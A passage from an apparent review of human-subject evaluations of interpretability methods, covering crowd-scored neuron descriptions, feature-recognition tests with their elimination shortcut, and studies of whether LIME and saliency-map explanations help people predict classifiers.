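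High scores on top images have misled people about real networks too. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, approximated Zhou and colleagues' score on AlexNet. They took the 60 images that activated a unit most and found the largest share belonging to one ImageNet category, instead of asking workers. They then examined the same units on all 721,536 training images that the network had classified correctly. The units that looked most selective missed many images of their category, fired on many images from other categories, or both. Gale and colleagues concluded that the hidden layers contain no object detectors.

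That conclusion may go too far, because ImageNet's categories are narrow. A unit that responds to dogs in general would seem to raise many false alarms if it were tested as a detector of any one breed. But there is still a gap between the top 60 images and the rest, and a researcher who shows workers only the top images can't see it.

### Correlation over all images

A score that covers all the images needs two numbers for each one. The activation aᵢ on image i comes from running the network. The other number, cᵢ, records whether the concept is present, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, or something in between if people are unsure. The Pearson correlation over N images is

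ρ = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ − μ_a)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

where μ_a and μ_c are the averages of the two numbers and σ_a and σ_c are their standard deviations. An image adds to the sum when the concept is present and the activation is above average, or when the concept is absent and the activation is below average. It subtracts from the sum when the two disagree. "Terrier" loses points for the labradors that activate the neuron, and "animal" loses points for the horses that don't.

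The workers act as annotators here. They get a phrase and a page of photographs and select the ones that show it.

Scoring descriptions with crowd workers is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues wanted to score descriptions on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They estimated that having three workers label each photograph for a single description would cost about $600. Comparing several methods on a few hundred neurons involves about a thousand descriptions.

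### Choosing which images to label

Labelling a random sample to save money fails for rare concepts, and most concepts are rare. Each ImageNet category has 50 photographs in the validation set, which is one in every thousand. If a researcher draws 90 photographs at random, there is a 91% chance that none shows a ground beetle. If none does, every cᵢ is 0, so the standard deviation σ_c is also 0 and the correlation is undefined.

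Researchers have tried mixing a neuron's top images with random ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also tested this, with 25 images from the most active 0.2% and 25 drawn at random. When the concept had extra labels, correlation dropped for only 60% of neurons on this mixed sample, compared with more than 99% on a uniform sample. The top images dominate the mixed sample's correlation, so it behaves much like recall.

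Importance sampling also favors informative images, but then corrects for the resulting bias. The contribution of image i, written zᵢ, is the product in the formula above divided by the two standard deviations. Images with zᵢ far from zero matter most for the estimate, typically because the neuron is very active and the concept is present. Ideally, the researcher would draw each image with a probability qᵢ proportional to the absolute value of zᵢ. This can't be done exactly, because zᵢ depends on a label the researcher hasn't bought yet.

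Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the missing label with a guess from SigLIP, a vision-language model like CLIP. They added a small constant to the products so that every image kept some chance of selection. After the workers had labelled the n selected images, the researchers estimated the correlation as

ρ ≈ (1/n) · Σ zᵢ / (N qᵢ)

Here N qᵢ is how many times as likely the image was to be drawn as under uniform sampling. An image that was 500 times as likely gets a weight of 1/500.

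Suppose half of the draws fall on the 50 beetle photographs, so 45 of the 90 images in the sample show a beetle. Without the division, the estimate would be that half of all photographs show beetles. But each beetle photograph had a 1 in 100 chance of being picked on each draw instead of 1 in 50,000, so it was over-represented by a factor of 500. Dividing one half by 500 gives one in a thousand, the true frequency. The researchers corrected the average and standard deviation of the labels in this way before computing the correlation.

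SigLIP's predictions only affect which photographs the workers see, and the weights compensate for that. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, but it still approaches the right value as the sample grows. With only 90 photographs, the extra noise could matter. When no such model is available, the researchers suggest choosing images by activation alone, which worked less well than SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling.

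In simulations, importance sampling needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy. The five-neuron MTurk pilot described earlier showed about the same reduction. From the pilot, the researchers expected their estimates to be off by 12% to 16% of the true correlation on average. The error may be larger for other neurons, since the researchers chose these five for having clear concepts such as "lizard".

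### Five methods compared

For the main study, Oikarinen and colleagues picked 100 neurons at random from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Five methods each produced a description of every neuron, so there were 1,000 descriptions to score. For each description, two workers labelled each of 90 images.

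Each task showed workers 15 photographs with an instruction such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle", and advised them to look up the term if it was unfamiliar. A task cost 6 cents, including MTurk's fee. Each description took 12 tasks, or 72 cents, and the whole study cost $720.

The researchers estimate that the same study would have cost $108,000, or $108 per description, without importance sampling and their more efficient way of combining the workers' answers. This estimate still assumes that workers label only a sample of the photographs, though a much larger one than the study used. Labelling all 50,000 photographs would have cost $600 per description, or about $600,000 for all 1,000 descriptions.

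The five methods were CLIP-Dissect, DnD, INVERT, MAIA and Linear Explanations. INVERT picks the ImageNet category, or group of categories, that best separates strong activations from weak ones. MAIA, an agent built on a language model, can look at a neuron's top images and edit or generate others before it writes a description. Linear Explanations can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, but in this study it was limited to a single concept, selected with the help of SigLIP.

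SigLIP therefore helped produce one of the competing descriptions and helped score all of them. It guided the choice of images and could also influence how the researchers combined the workers' answers. Their formula, which a later section explains, starts from a prior, an estimate of how likely an image is to show the concept before any worker has seen it. This estimate can come from SigLIP or be set to 1% for every image (the uniform prior), in which case the final labels depend only on the workers. Labels based on the SigLIP prior might give an advantage to a method that also picks concepts with SigLIP, so the results under the uniform prior are the fairer comparison.

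| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, uniform prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.124 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| DnD | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

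Linear Explanations comes first in every column, so its lead does not depend on the SigLIP prior, though the size of the lead partly does. Under the uniform prior, it leads the runner-up by 0.02 on ResNet-50 and 0.03 on ViT-B-16, and the standard errors of the averages involved are between 0.011 and 0.018. Under the SigLIP prior, the leads grow to 0.03 and 0.05. The uniform columns support the claim that Linear Explanations is probably the best of the five on these layers, by a modest amount. They provide little evidence about the order of the other four, which changes from one network to the next.

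In the rating test on ResNet-50, workers picked DnD's descriptions more than twice as often as CLIP-Dissect's. When the descriptions are scored by correlation, the two methods are close on ResNet-50 and CLIP-Dissect is well ahead on ViT-B-16. The studies aren't fully comparable, because the rating test covered four layers of each network, while the correlation study covered only a late one and ran DnD with a different language model. But Oikarinen and colleagues' explanation, which fits the terrier example, is that DnD and MAIA concentrate on the images that activate a neuron most, so their descriptions tend to be too specific and miss weaker activations. Workers who see only those images can't penalise this, and may well reward it. The researchers add that these more complex methods are less consistent and describe some neurons badly.

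In both studies, the winning method came from the team that ran the study. Members of the second team had developed three of the five methods, including the two with the highest averages. They also used an automatic score based on SigLIP to choose the five from a longer list, so workers never evaluated the methods that SigLIP rated poorly. SigLIP's ranking later resembled the workers'. Linear Explanations was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of a neuron's activations, and correlation measures how well a description fits that range. That is a fair advantage if the aim is to describe all of a neuron's activity, but it would help if another team repeated the comparison.

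All the correlations are low. A concept that correlates with a neuron's activation at 0.195 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in that activation. Some of the correlations are lower because workers make mistakes, but much of the problem is probably that one concept can't fully describe a neuron that responds to several. Letting Linear Explanations combine concepts, about two per neuron on ViT-B-16, raised its automatic score on that model from 0.30 to 0.35. The researchers did not test the longer descriptions with workers because each additional concept needs its own labels.

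The choice of workers also affects the scores. Someone who doesn't know what a ground beetle looks like will mislabel it, even if advised to look it up, and the description then gets a lower score than it deserves. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that a crowd study may favour simple descriptions for this reason, and suggest recruiting experts for specialised subjects.

### What the neuron does to the output

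A correlation also depends on the photographs used to compute it. If blue jays in a dataset nearly always sit on branches, a neuron that responds to branches will correlate with "blue jay". DnD's generated pictures are meant to address this, because a researcher can ask for a blue jay on a lawn and see whether the neuron still fires. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that a picture generated for one phrase has no reliable labels for other concepts in it, so scores based on such pictures favour descriptions that are too specific.

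Even a perfect correlation on perfectly varied photographs would not show how the activation affects the network's output, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring that effect requires an intervention, like the one on the "blue feathers" feature described earlier.

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to find neurons that responded to text in a classifier whose training images contained text that revealed the label. Deleting those neurons made the classifier more accurate on images where the text was misleading. This is evidence that the neurons they chose using the descriptions affected the classifier's output.

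Bai and colleagues deleted neurons from a network that sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land cover. DnD had described 42% of the neurons in one late layer as related to fishing. Deleting all of them left accuracy at 95.26% overall and unchanged for every class. Deleting the 30% of neurons that DnD had described as pink or purple reduced accuracy to 24%. The researchers did not report deleting an equal number of random neurons from that layer, so the drop can't be attributed to colour alone. The "fishing" neurons may have hardly responded to satellite images, since DnD also used ordinary photographs to describe them.

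## Testing whether people can recognise a network's features

People can often recognise a pattern that they can't name. A neuron may respond to a certain kind of curve or to a mottled texture, and a worker who struggles to describe the pattern in a phrase may still easily spot another example. Researchers can test recognition without words by showing people images that activate a neuron and asking them to pick out another image that does. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) developed a laboratory test of this kind in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and later studies ran it on MTurk.

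### A single trial

Suppose a neuron responds to blue feathers. The right side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate it strongly, all of them blue birds, and the left side shows nine that activate it least, perhaps brick walls. Two new photographs, a kingfisher and another brick wall, appear in the middle, and the participant has to choose the one that also activates the neuron strongly. They click a number from 1 to 3 under that photograph to record both their choice and their confidence. The screen then shows which photograph was correct.

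Participants don't need to know what a neuron is. Borowski and colleagues showed lay participants a computer program's "favorite images" and asked which of two new images would be another favourite. This is forward simulation of one neuron instead of the whole model. The researchers score each answer against the neuron's actual activation, and random guessing would be right half the time on average.

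The researchers wanted to know the best people could do, so they took the two new photographs from the extremes of the neuron's range. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

### Photographs and synthetic images

Borowski and colleagues set out to evaluate feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made to activate one neuron as strongly as possible. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation. Many researchers had used these images to interpret networks, and the study included ordinary photographs only as a simple baseline.

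People judged neurons more accurately with photographs as reference images than with synthetic images. In the first experiment, ten people judged 45 neurons from GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. They were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no reference images. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 neurons, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image.

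Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as references, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good defence, but synthetic images are also meant to show which part of a picture matters. A synthetic image for a feather neuron should contain only what activates it, without the beaks and sky that also appear in photographs.

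*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) tested that claim on MTurk. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron, each with a square patch over a different spot, and chose the copy that activated the neuron more. One patch was in the position that reduced the activation most, and the other was in the position that reduced it least. Participants chose correctly about 67% of the time, whether their reference images were synthetic, photographic or a mixture. Those who saw no reference images chose correctly 60% of the time.

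People who know nothing about a neuron can beat a coin toss on this task, probably by assuming that it responds to whatever is prominent in the picture. The researchers found that always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63% correct answers, and always choosing the one whose patch hid the more uniform area did equally well. The baseline was therefore about 60%, and the reference images added only about seven points.

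Borowski and colleagues also compared ten people who knew about convolutional networks with 13 who didn't, and found no significant difference. A moderate difference could go unnoticed in groups that small. But when the team repeated the main comparison on MTurk, photographs were again more helpful than synthetic images. This is better evidence that crowdworkers can do the task.

### Nine models compared

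Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the original test to find out whether neurons in larger and more accurate networks are easier to recognise. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more neurons and might not need one neuron to respond to several unrelated things.

The researchers compared nine image models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million learned weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million. They drew 84 neurons at random from each model, and 30 MTurk participants judged each neuron with each kind of reference image. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks, which a later section describes.

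With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. Few of the differences between models were statistically significant, and none reached the ten percentage points that the researchers considered relevant in practice. Participants did better on GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine models, than on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. The models' classification accuracy varied much more, from about 60% to 85%. Participants also did better with photographs than with synthetic images for every model that the researchers tested with both.

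If people either recognise a feature or guess, a score of 80% means that they recognised it in 60% of the trials, because half of their guesses in the other 40% were right. But they recognise features this often only when they choose between photographs from the two extremes. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models, keeping the extreme reference images but asking people to choose between less extreme photographs. Scores fell sharply even when the strongly activating photograph was at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. With synthetic references they fell almost to 50%.

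An image at the 99th percentile activates the neuron more strongly than almost all others, but about 13,000 of ImageNet's training photographs activate it more strongly still. The sharp fall suggests that participants had learned what the very top images look like and little about the rest of the neuron's range, much as workers who see only terriers can't tell that a neuron responds to all dogs. The neurons that people recognised best in the easy test weren't reliably the ones they recognised well in the harder versions.

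Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) is one of the works that use software instead of people for the test. A later section covers this approach.

### The elimination shortcut

In the trial with the blue birds, a participant can notice that one of the new photographs shows a brick wall, like the nine images on the left, and conclude that the other photograph must be the answer. The participant can do this without looking at the blue birds, and would be right whatever the neuron responded to.

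In interviews for the laboratory study, a few participants told Borowski and colleagues that the choice was trivial if they could easily identify the weakly activating photograph. The second experiment followed up on these remarks, and scores tended to be higher when the weakly activating reference images were on the screen. The researchers took this as a sign that such images are informative. They do show what suppresses a neuron, but someone who knows only that can't say what the neuron detects.

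In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people perform without useful examples of what activates the neuron. In trials for two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the neuron's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what the neuron responds to, so participants should have scored 50% if the test measured only recognition of the feature.

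For ResNet-50, 62 participants did 2,480 trials and were right 60.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 58.1% to 62.0%. For ViT-B/32, 46 participants did 1,840 trials and were right 53.6% of the time, with an interval from 51.3% to 55.9%. Each person did 40 trials, and answers from the same person tend to be alike, so these intervals are probably too narrow (a later section explains why). That matters more for ViT-B/32, whose interval begins just above 50%.

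The real baseline may be higher than these figures. Participants saw middle-ranked images, which carried no useful information, in place of the strongly activating ones. Some people may have tried to match the new photographs to these images and chosen wrongly, when elimination alone would have given the right answer.

### Whether the ranking reverses

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues argue that these scores aren't comparable, because the shortcut helps more with one model than with the other, and that the ranking reverses when each model's baseline is subtracted from its score. Another common correction divides the gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible, and the ranking does not reverse when that correction is used.

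| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Score minus baseline | 23 points | 26 points |
| Gain as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(Colin and colleagues give the second difference as 27 points, probably because they subtracted before rounding.)

Suppose that participants recognise the feature in a share k of the trials, and that in the others they fall back on the shortcut, which gives the right answer with probability b. Their score p is then

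p = k + (1 − k) · b

and solving for k gives

k = (p − b) / (1 − b)

This is the last row of the table. Subtraction gives p − b, which equals k · (1 − b), so the result depends on the baseline as well as on how often people recognise the feature. A model with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain up to 46.4. If people understood both models equally well, the second would get the higher score after subtraction.

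The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the shortcut works equally well on features people recognise and features they don't. The baselines are also uncertain by about two points in either direction, which alone shifts each corrected figure by about as much, so a difference of 0.6 between the corrected figures is not meaningful.

The objection to the raw ranking still holds. If people recognised the feature in 57% of the trials for both models, the 6.4-point gap between the baselines would by itself produce a gap of about 2.8 points in the raw scores, nearly all of the three points that Zimmermann and colleagues observed. The data therefore don't show which of the two models is easier to understand. They only slightly weaken the broader finding that larger and newer models were not much easier to understand, unless some of the other seven models have very different baselines. Colin and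 colleagues did not measure those baselines.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tests in which participants cannot find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. Both tests use features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. To compare similar features across models, they chose 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad category, and took the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

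In each trial, the participant first studies one feature by looking at a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate the feature strongly, and a heat map of each photograph that marks where the feature is active. In the first test, they see a new photograph and click where they think the feature will be. In the second, they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

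The researchers score a click against a heat map of the new photograph, which the participant doesn't see. Let p be the share of the map's pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the map's average heat. The score s is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

For example, a participant may be looking for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay on a branch. The heat is concentrated on the bird, so most pixels are cooler than average, and m might be 0.70. If the participant clicks on the wing, at a pixel hotter than 94% of the map, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.90. If they click on the branch, at a pixel hotter than 35% of the map, the score is 0.5 · 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.25.

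Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance so that scores can be compared between concentrated and spread-out features, but 0.5 is the score for clicking on a pixel of average heat. Someone who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5 · m, which is 0.40 on this map and would be 0.5 only if m were 0.50. This puts concentrated features at a slight disadvantage. People with no idea what the feature is probably won't click at random, though. They may well click on the main object, as many people in effect seem to have done in the occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. The instructions warned participants that the feature might not be about the main object, but Colin and colleagues did not repeat their control, which used uninformative reference images, for the click test, so the score for this strategy is unknown.

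The researchers score descriptions in two ways. The first, plausibility, uses CLIP to measure how well the text matches small crops from the nine top photographs, taken where the feature is most active. Scores ran from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of a different feature averaged 0.19. The second, agreement, measures how similar different participants' descriptions are in meaning.

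Like ratings against top images, the match score can favour descriptions that are too specific, and agreement can reflect a shared misreading.

### Six models compared

Colin and colleagues ran both tests on Prolific and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. All except ViT-S are about the same size. The table gives the median for each test and the average confidence. Click scores are multiplied by 100.

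| Model | Click score | Match with images | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on every measure of understanding, and the researchers conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised models of the same size. But ViT-B was the only supervised model of that size. The smaller ViT-S also did better on the descriptions, but its click score was about the same as CLIP's and DINOv3's. The choice of features may also have helped the supervised models, because the researchers picked features that mattered for sorting photographs into labelled categories, the kind of task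 supervised models are trained to do.

The match scores might be unfair because CLIP is one of the models being compared and is also used to compute the scores. The researchers therefore rescored the descriptions with six other vision-language models. ViT-B still ranked above the four foundation models, and SigLIP still ranked last.

The click scores depend on the heat maps, which come from an attribution method called RISE. RISE hides random parts of a photograph many times and records how the feature's activation changes. Like saliency maps, the resulting heat maps may be wrong. Participants study RISE maps before they click, so someone who has learned to predict the maps will get a high score even if the maps are wrong.

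As a check, Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with maps from another method, HSIC. All the scores fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained the two lowest. The finding that people had more trouble locating features in those two models is therefore fairly reliable, but the general advantage of supervised models on the click test depends on which maps are used.

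### Confidence in features

Participants were, on average, most confident about DINOv2's features, although of the six models it had the lowest click score, the second-lowest match score and the least agreement between participants' descriptions. Confidence wasn't always misleading, since SigLIP had the lowest average confidence and also scored poorly. The differences in average confidence were small, ranging from 3.38 to 3.68.

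Confidence was a better guide to whether a single answer was correct in Zimmermann and colleagues' study of nine models. When the reference images were photographs, the most confident answers were correct more often than the least confident ones for almost all the models. With synthetic references, this was true of two models at most. Participants chose between two photographs and, unlike people who write descriptions, saw the right answer after each trial, which may have helped them learn when to trust their judgement.

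### Explaining the differences

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties of the models that correlate with higher scores. The clearest was locality, which is how much a feature's heat is concentrated in a small part of the image. Across the models, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with the match score and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a feature that is active in one small area gives people something definite to point at and name.

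The researchers acknowledge that the result still rests on six models, and they tested more than two dozen correlations of this kind. They also calculated locality from RISE maps, the same maps they used to score the clicks and position the crops for the match score. Of the three measures, only agreement is scored without the maps, and its correlation with locality was barely significant (p = 0.048).

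The small number of models is a bigger problem for the paper's other conclusion, that interpretability is unrelated to performance. With six models, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.8 or below roughly −0.8 to be statistically significant. The match score had a correlation of −0.77 with performance at dividing images into labelled regions, which the researchers count as no significant relationship. That result is compatible with no relationship, but also with a strong tendency for more capable models to be harder to understand.

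DINOv3 gives some reason for optimism, because it performs well on such tasks and has a click score 8.6 points above DINOv2's. Colin and colleagues point out that its training explicitly encourages local features. But the two models differ in other ways, so we can't conclude from this comparison that locality caused the higher score. Researchers could test this by training the same model with and without that part of the objective and running the click test on both.

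## Testing whether explanations help people predict a model

Someone who understands how a bird classifier works should be able to predict what label it will give a photograph they haven't seen before. Forward simulation, described earlier, tests this. To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers also need people who make the same predictions without it. The basic measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanations) − (accuracy without explanations)

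Suppose two groups study the same 12 photographs, each with the label the classifier gave it, and one group also sees a saliency map for each photograph. Both groups then look at 20 new photographs, without maps, and predict whether the classifier will label each one "blue jay". The group that studied the maps gets 14 right on average (70%) and the other group gets 12 (60%), so the gain is 10 percentage points. A researcher who had tested only the group with maps would have compared 70% with the 50% expected from guessing and credited the maps with a gain of 20 points.

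### Designing a fair test

An explanation can raise people's scores without teaching them anything about the model if it reveals the answer. In the version of forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, participants see an input together with its explanation and then predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations reveal that output. For example, explanations from LIME, a method described below, include a predicted probability, which participants can read off. Participants would also score 100% if each photograph had a coloured frame, blue when the model's output was "blue jay" and grey otherwise. Researchers can prevent this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another.

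They can also use a form of counterfactual simulation in which participants see an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. The explanation can't contain the answer, because it was written for the original input. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that the output stayed the same half the time, since otherwise "no change" might be a good guess. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the version described earlier, in which participants make the edit themselves.

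Participants can also predict a model's outputs well by ignoring the model and answering the question themselves. If a classifier is right about 90% of bird photographs, a birdwatcher who names each bird correctly will match its output 90% of the time. If the test set has equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, the same birdwatcher will match only half of them. However, participants then see many more errors than users would, so explanations may improve their predictions by a different amount than in ordinary use.

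Hase and Bansal also made participants answer every question. If people can skip questions, an explanation that applies to only a few inputs can get a high score on those few. Their study was the first to combine compulsory answers with separate test inputs, a comparison with unexplained examples, and balanced outputs.

Predictions must also be scored against the AI's actual outputs. Many explanations are simplified models of the AI, and a participant who has perfectly learned an inaccurate one will mispredict the AI wherever the two differ. *Rules or Weights?* distinguishes between predictions that match the AI and predictions that match the simplified model.

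### LIME's experiments on MTurk

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reported some of the best-known early evidence that explanations help crowdworkers. Their method, LIME, explains one prediction by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of one input. For a document, it makes thousands of copies with random words deleted and runs each copy z through the model. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few words, g, that makes

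Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where f(z) is the model's output for the copy and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The words in g and their weights are the explanation.

The researchers trained two classifiers to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One learned from the original posts, in which some incidental words indicate the group. For example, "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are from the atheism group. The other classifier learned from the same posts with many of these words removed. The first classifier did better on other posts from the newsgroups (94.0% correct against 88.6%) but worse on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

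MTurk workers looked at explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the test had 100 workers. The workers were good at picking the better classifier, and did best with LIME explanations of documents selected to cover the most influential words.

In another experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten workers each looked at ten explained documents, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five new workers then corrected each of these ten classifiers, and another five corrected each of those, producing 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers knew nothing about machine learning and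 each spent under four minutes on a round. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove, since at least half of them marked 174 of the roughly 200 words removed.

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that neither experiment had a group without explanations or a test of statistical significance. In the first, guessing would have been right half the time, which partly makes up for the missing group. In the second, workers might have removed many of the same words from a list without weights.

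Workers in both experiments chose or repaired a classifier instead of predicting its outputs, so neither experiment was a forward simulation. Both experiments also involved a fault that anyone can see in a list of words, because "Posting" and "Host" have nothing to do with religion. A third experiment, with 27 graduate students instead of crowdworkers, used a similarly visible fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

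### A small gain and a loss with saliency maps

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study by the critics of LIME's experiments, did use forward simulation. In an online study, 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat (or, in other trials, a horse) in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones that the classifier had got right or wrong. Half of the participants saw saliency maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they had to make a prediction about.

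Participants who saw the maps were 60.7% accurate, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one correct answer in 14. Both groups would have done better by always predicting that the classifier would report the animal. It did so in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so this strategy would have scored 71%. The examples could have suggested it, since the classifier had reported the animal in nine out of every 12.

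The gain seems to have come from photographs the classifier got wrong. When it missed the animal, participants were right 36.7% of the time overall and apparently 43.8% with maps, which implies about 30% without them. For false alarms, the same calculation gives 49% with maps and 45% without. On correct detections, the two groups must have been almost equal, at about 79%. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about particular kinds of outcome, partly because they included no photographs in which the classifier correctly reported no animal.

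Shen and Huang tested only images that a model had mislabelled, and saliency maps made people worse at predicting the wrong label. MTurk workers saw a photograph and its correct label, and were told that an algorithm had mislabelled it. They then had to pick the algorithm's label from five options. The other four were drawn at random from ImageNet's remaining labels, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. One group also saw five saliency maps of the photograph, made with three methods.

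Workers with maps were right 73% of the time, and workers without them 81%. Most workers had taken part in both conditions, which used different photographs, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 200 new photographs and two separate groups of workers. This time, workers were right 63% of the time with maps and 73% without.

Shen and Huang had sorted the errors by their probable cause. The largest category in the repeat experiment was 112 photographs of objects that looked like something else. Maps lowered accuracy on these from 84% to 66%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Workers probably did so well without maps because of the options they were given. If a classifier mistakes one breed of dog for another, the wrong breed may be the only dog among five random labels, and a worker can find it by choosing the option that looks most like the photograph. Maps can only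 distract workers from this strategy. When the classifier had labelled the wrong object or relied on only part of one, workers did slightly better with maps in both experiments, but the differences were not significant.

The experiments can't separate the effects of the five kinds of map, because workers saw them all together. Workers also got no practice relating maps to labels. The loss is therefore good evidence against showing untrained users a page of maps beside a misclassified photograph, but weaker evidence that maps contain nothing useful.

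### Text and tabular data

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations work better for models that classify text or tabular data rather than images. They trained and tested 32 undergraduates in person instead of using crowdworkers. Each student had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a model would call a sentence from a film review positive or negative. Others predicted whether a model would put someone's income above $50,000, given a table of facts about the person.

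Each participant saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME's weighted words or attributes.
- Anchor's rules, which state conditions under which the prediction rarely changes.
- A prototype, which is a similar known case that the model compares with the input.
- A decision boundary path, which shows small edits that lead to the opposite prediction.
- A composite of the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same outputs again. The researchers measured the change in each person's accuracy. They also used counterfactual tests, and collected 2,166 answers in all.

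LIME raised people's accuracy in predicting the model on the income data by 11.3 points, from an average of about 71% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). No method clearly improved accuracy on film reviews. When the researchers instead grouped the answers by type of test, prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test (interval about 1 to 18) but did not help in the forward test.

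These two results should be treated with caution. The researchers made 20 comparisons, and on average about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped. The comparisons also overlap, because the two groupings use the same answers. The composite explanation included LIME's weights but raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points. Either the additional material made the weights less helpful, or the estimate for LIME or the composite is fairly inaccurate. The intervals for most methods are also wide enough to include a gain of ten points, so the study doesn't show that the other explanations are useless.

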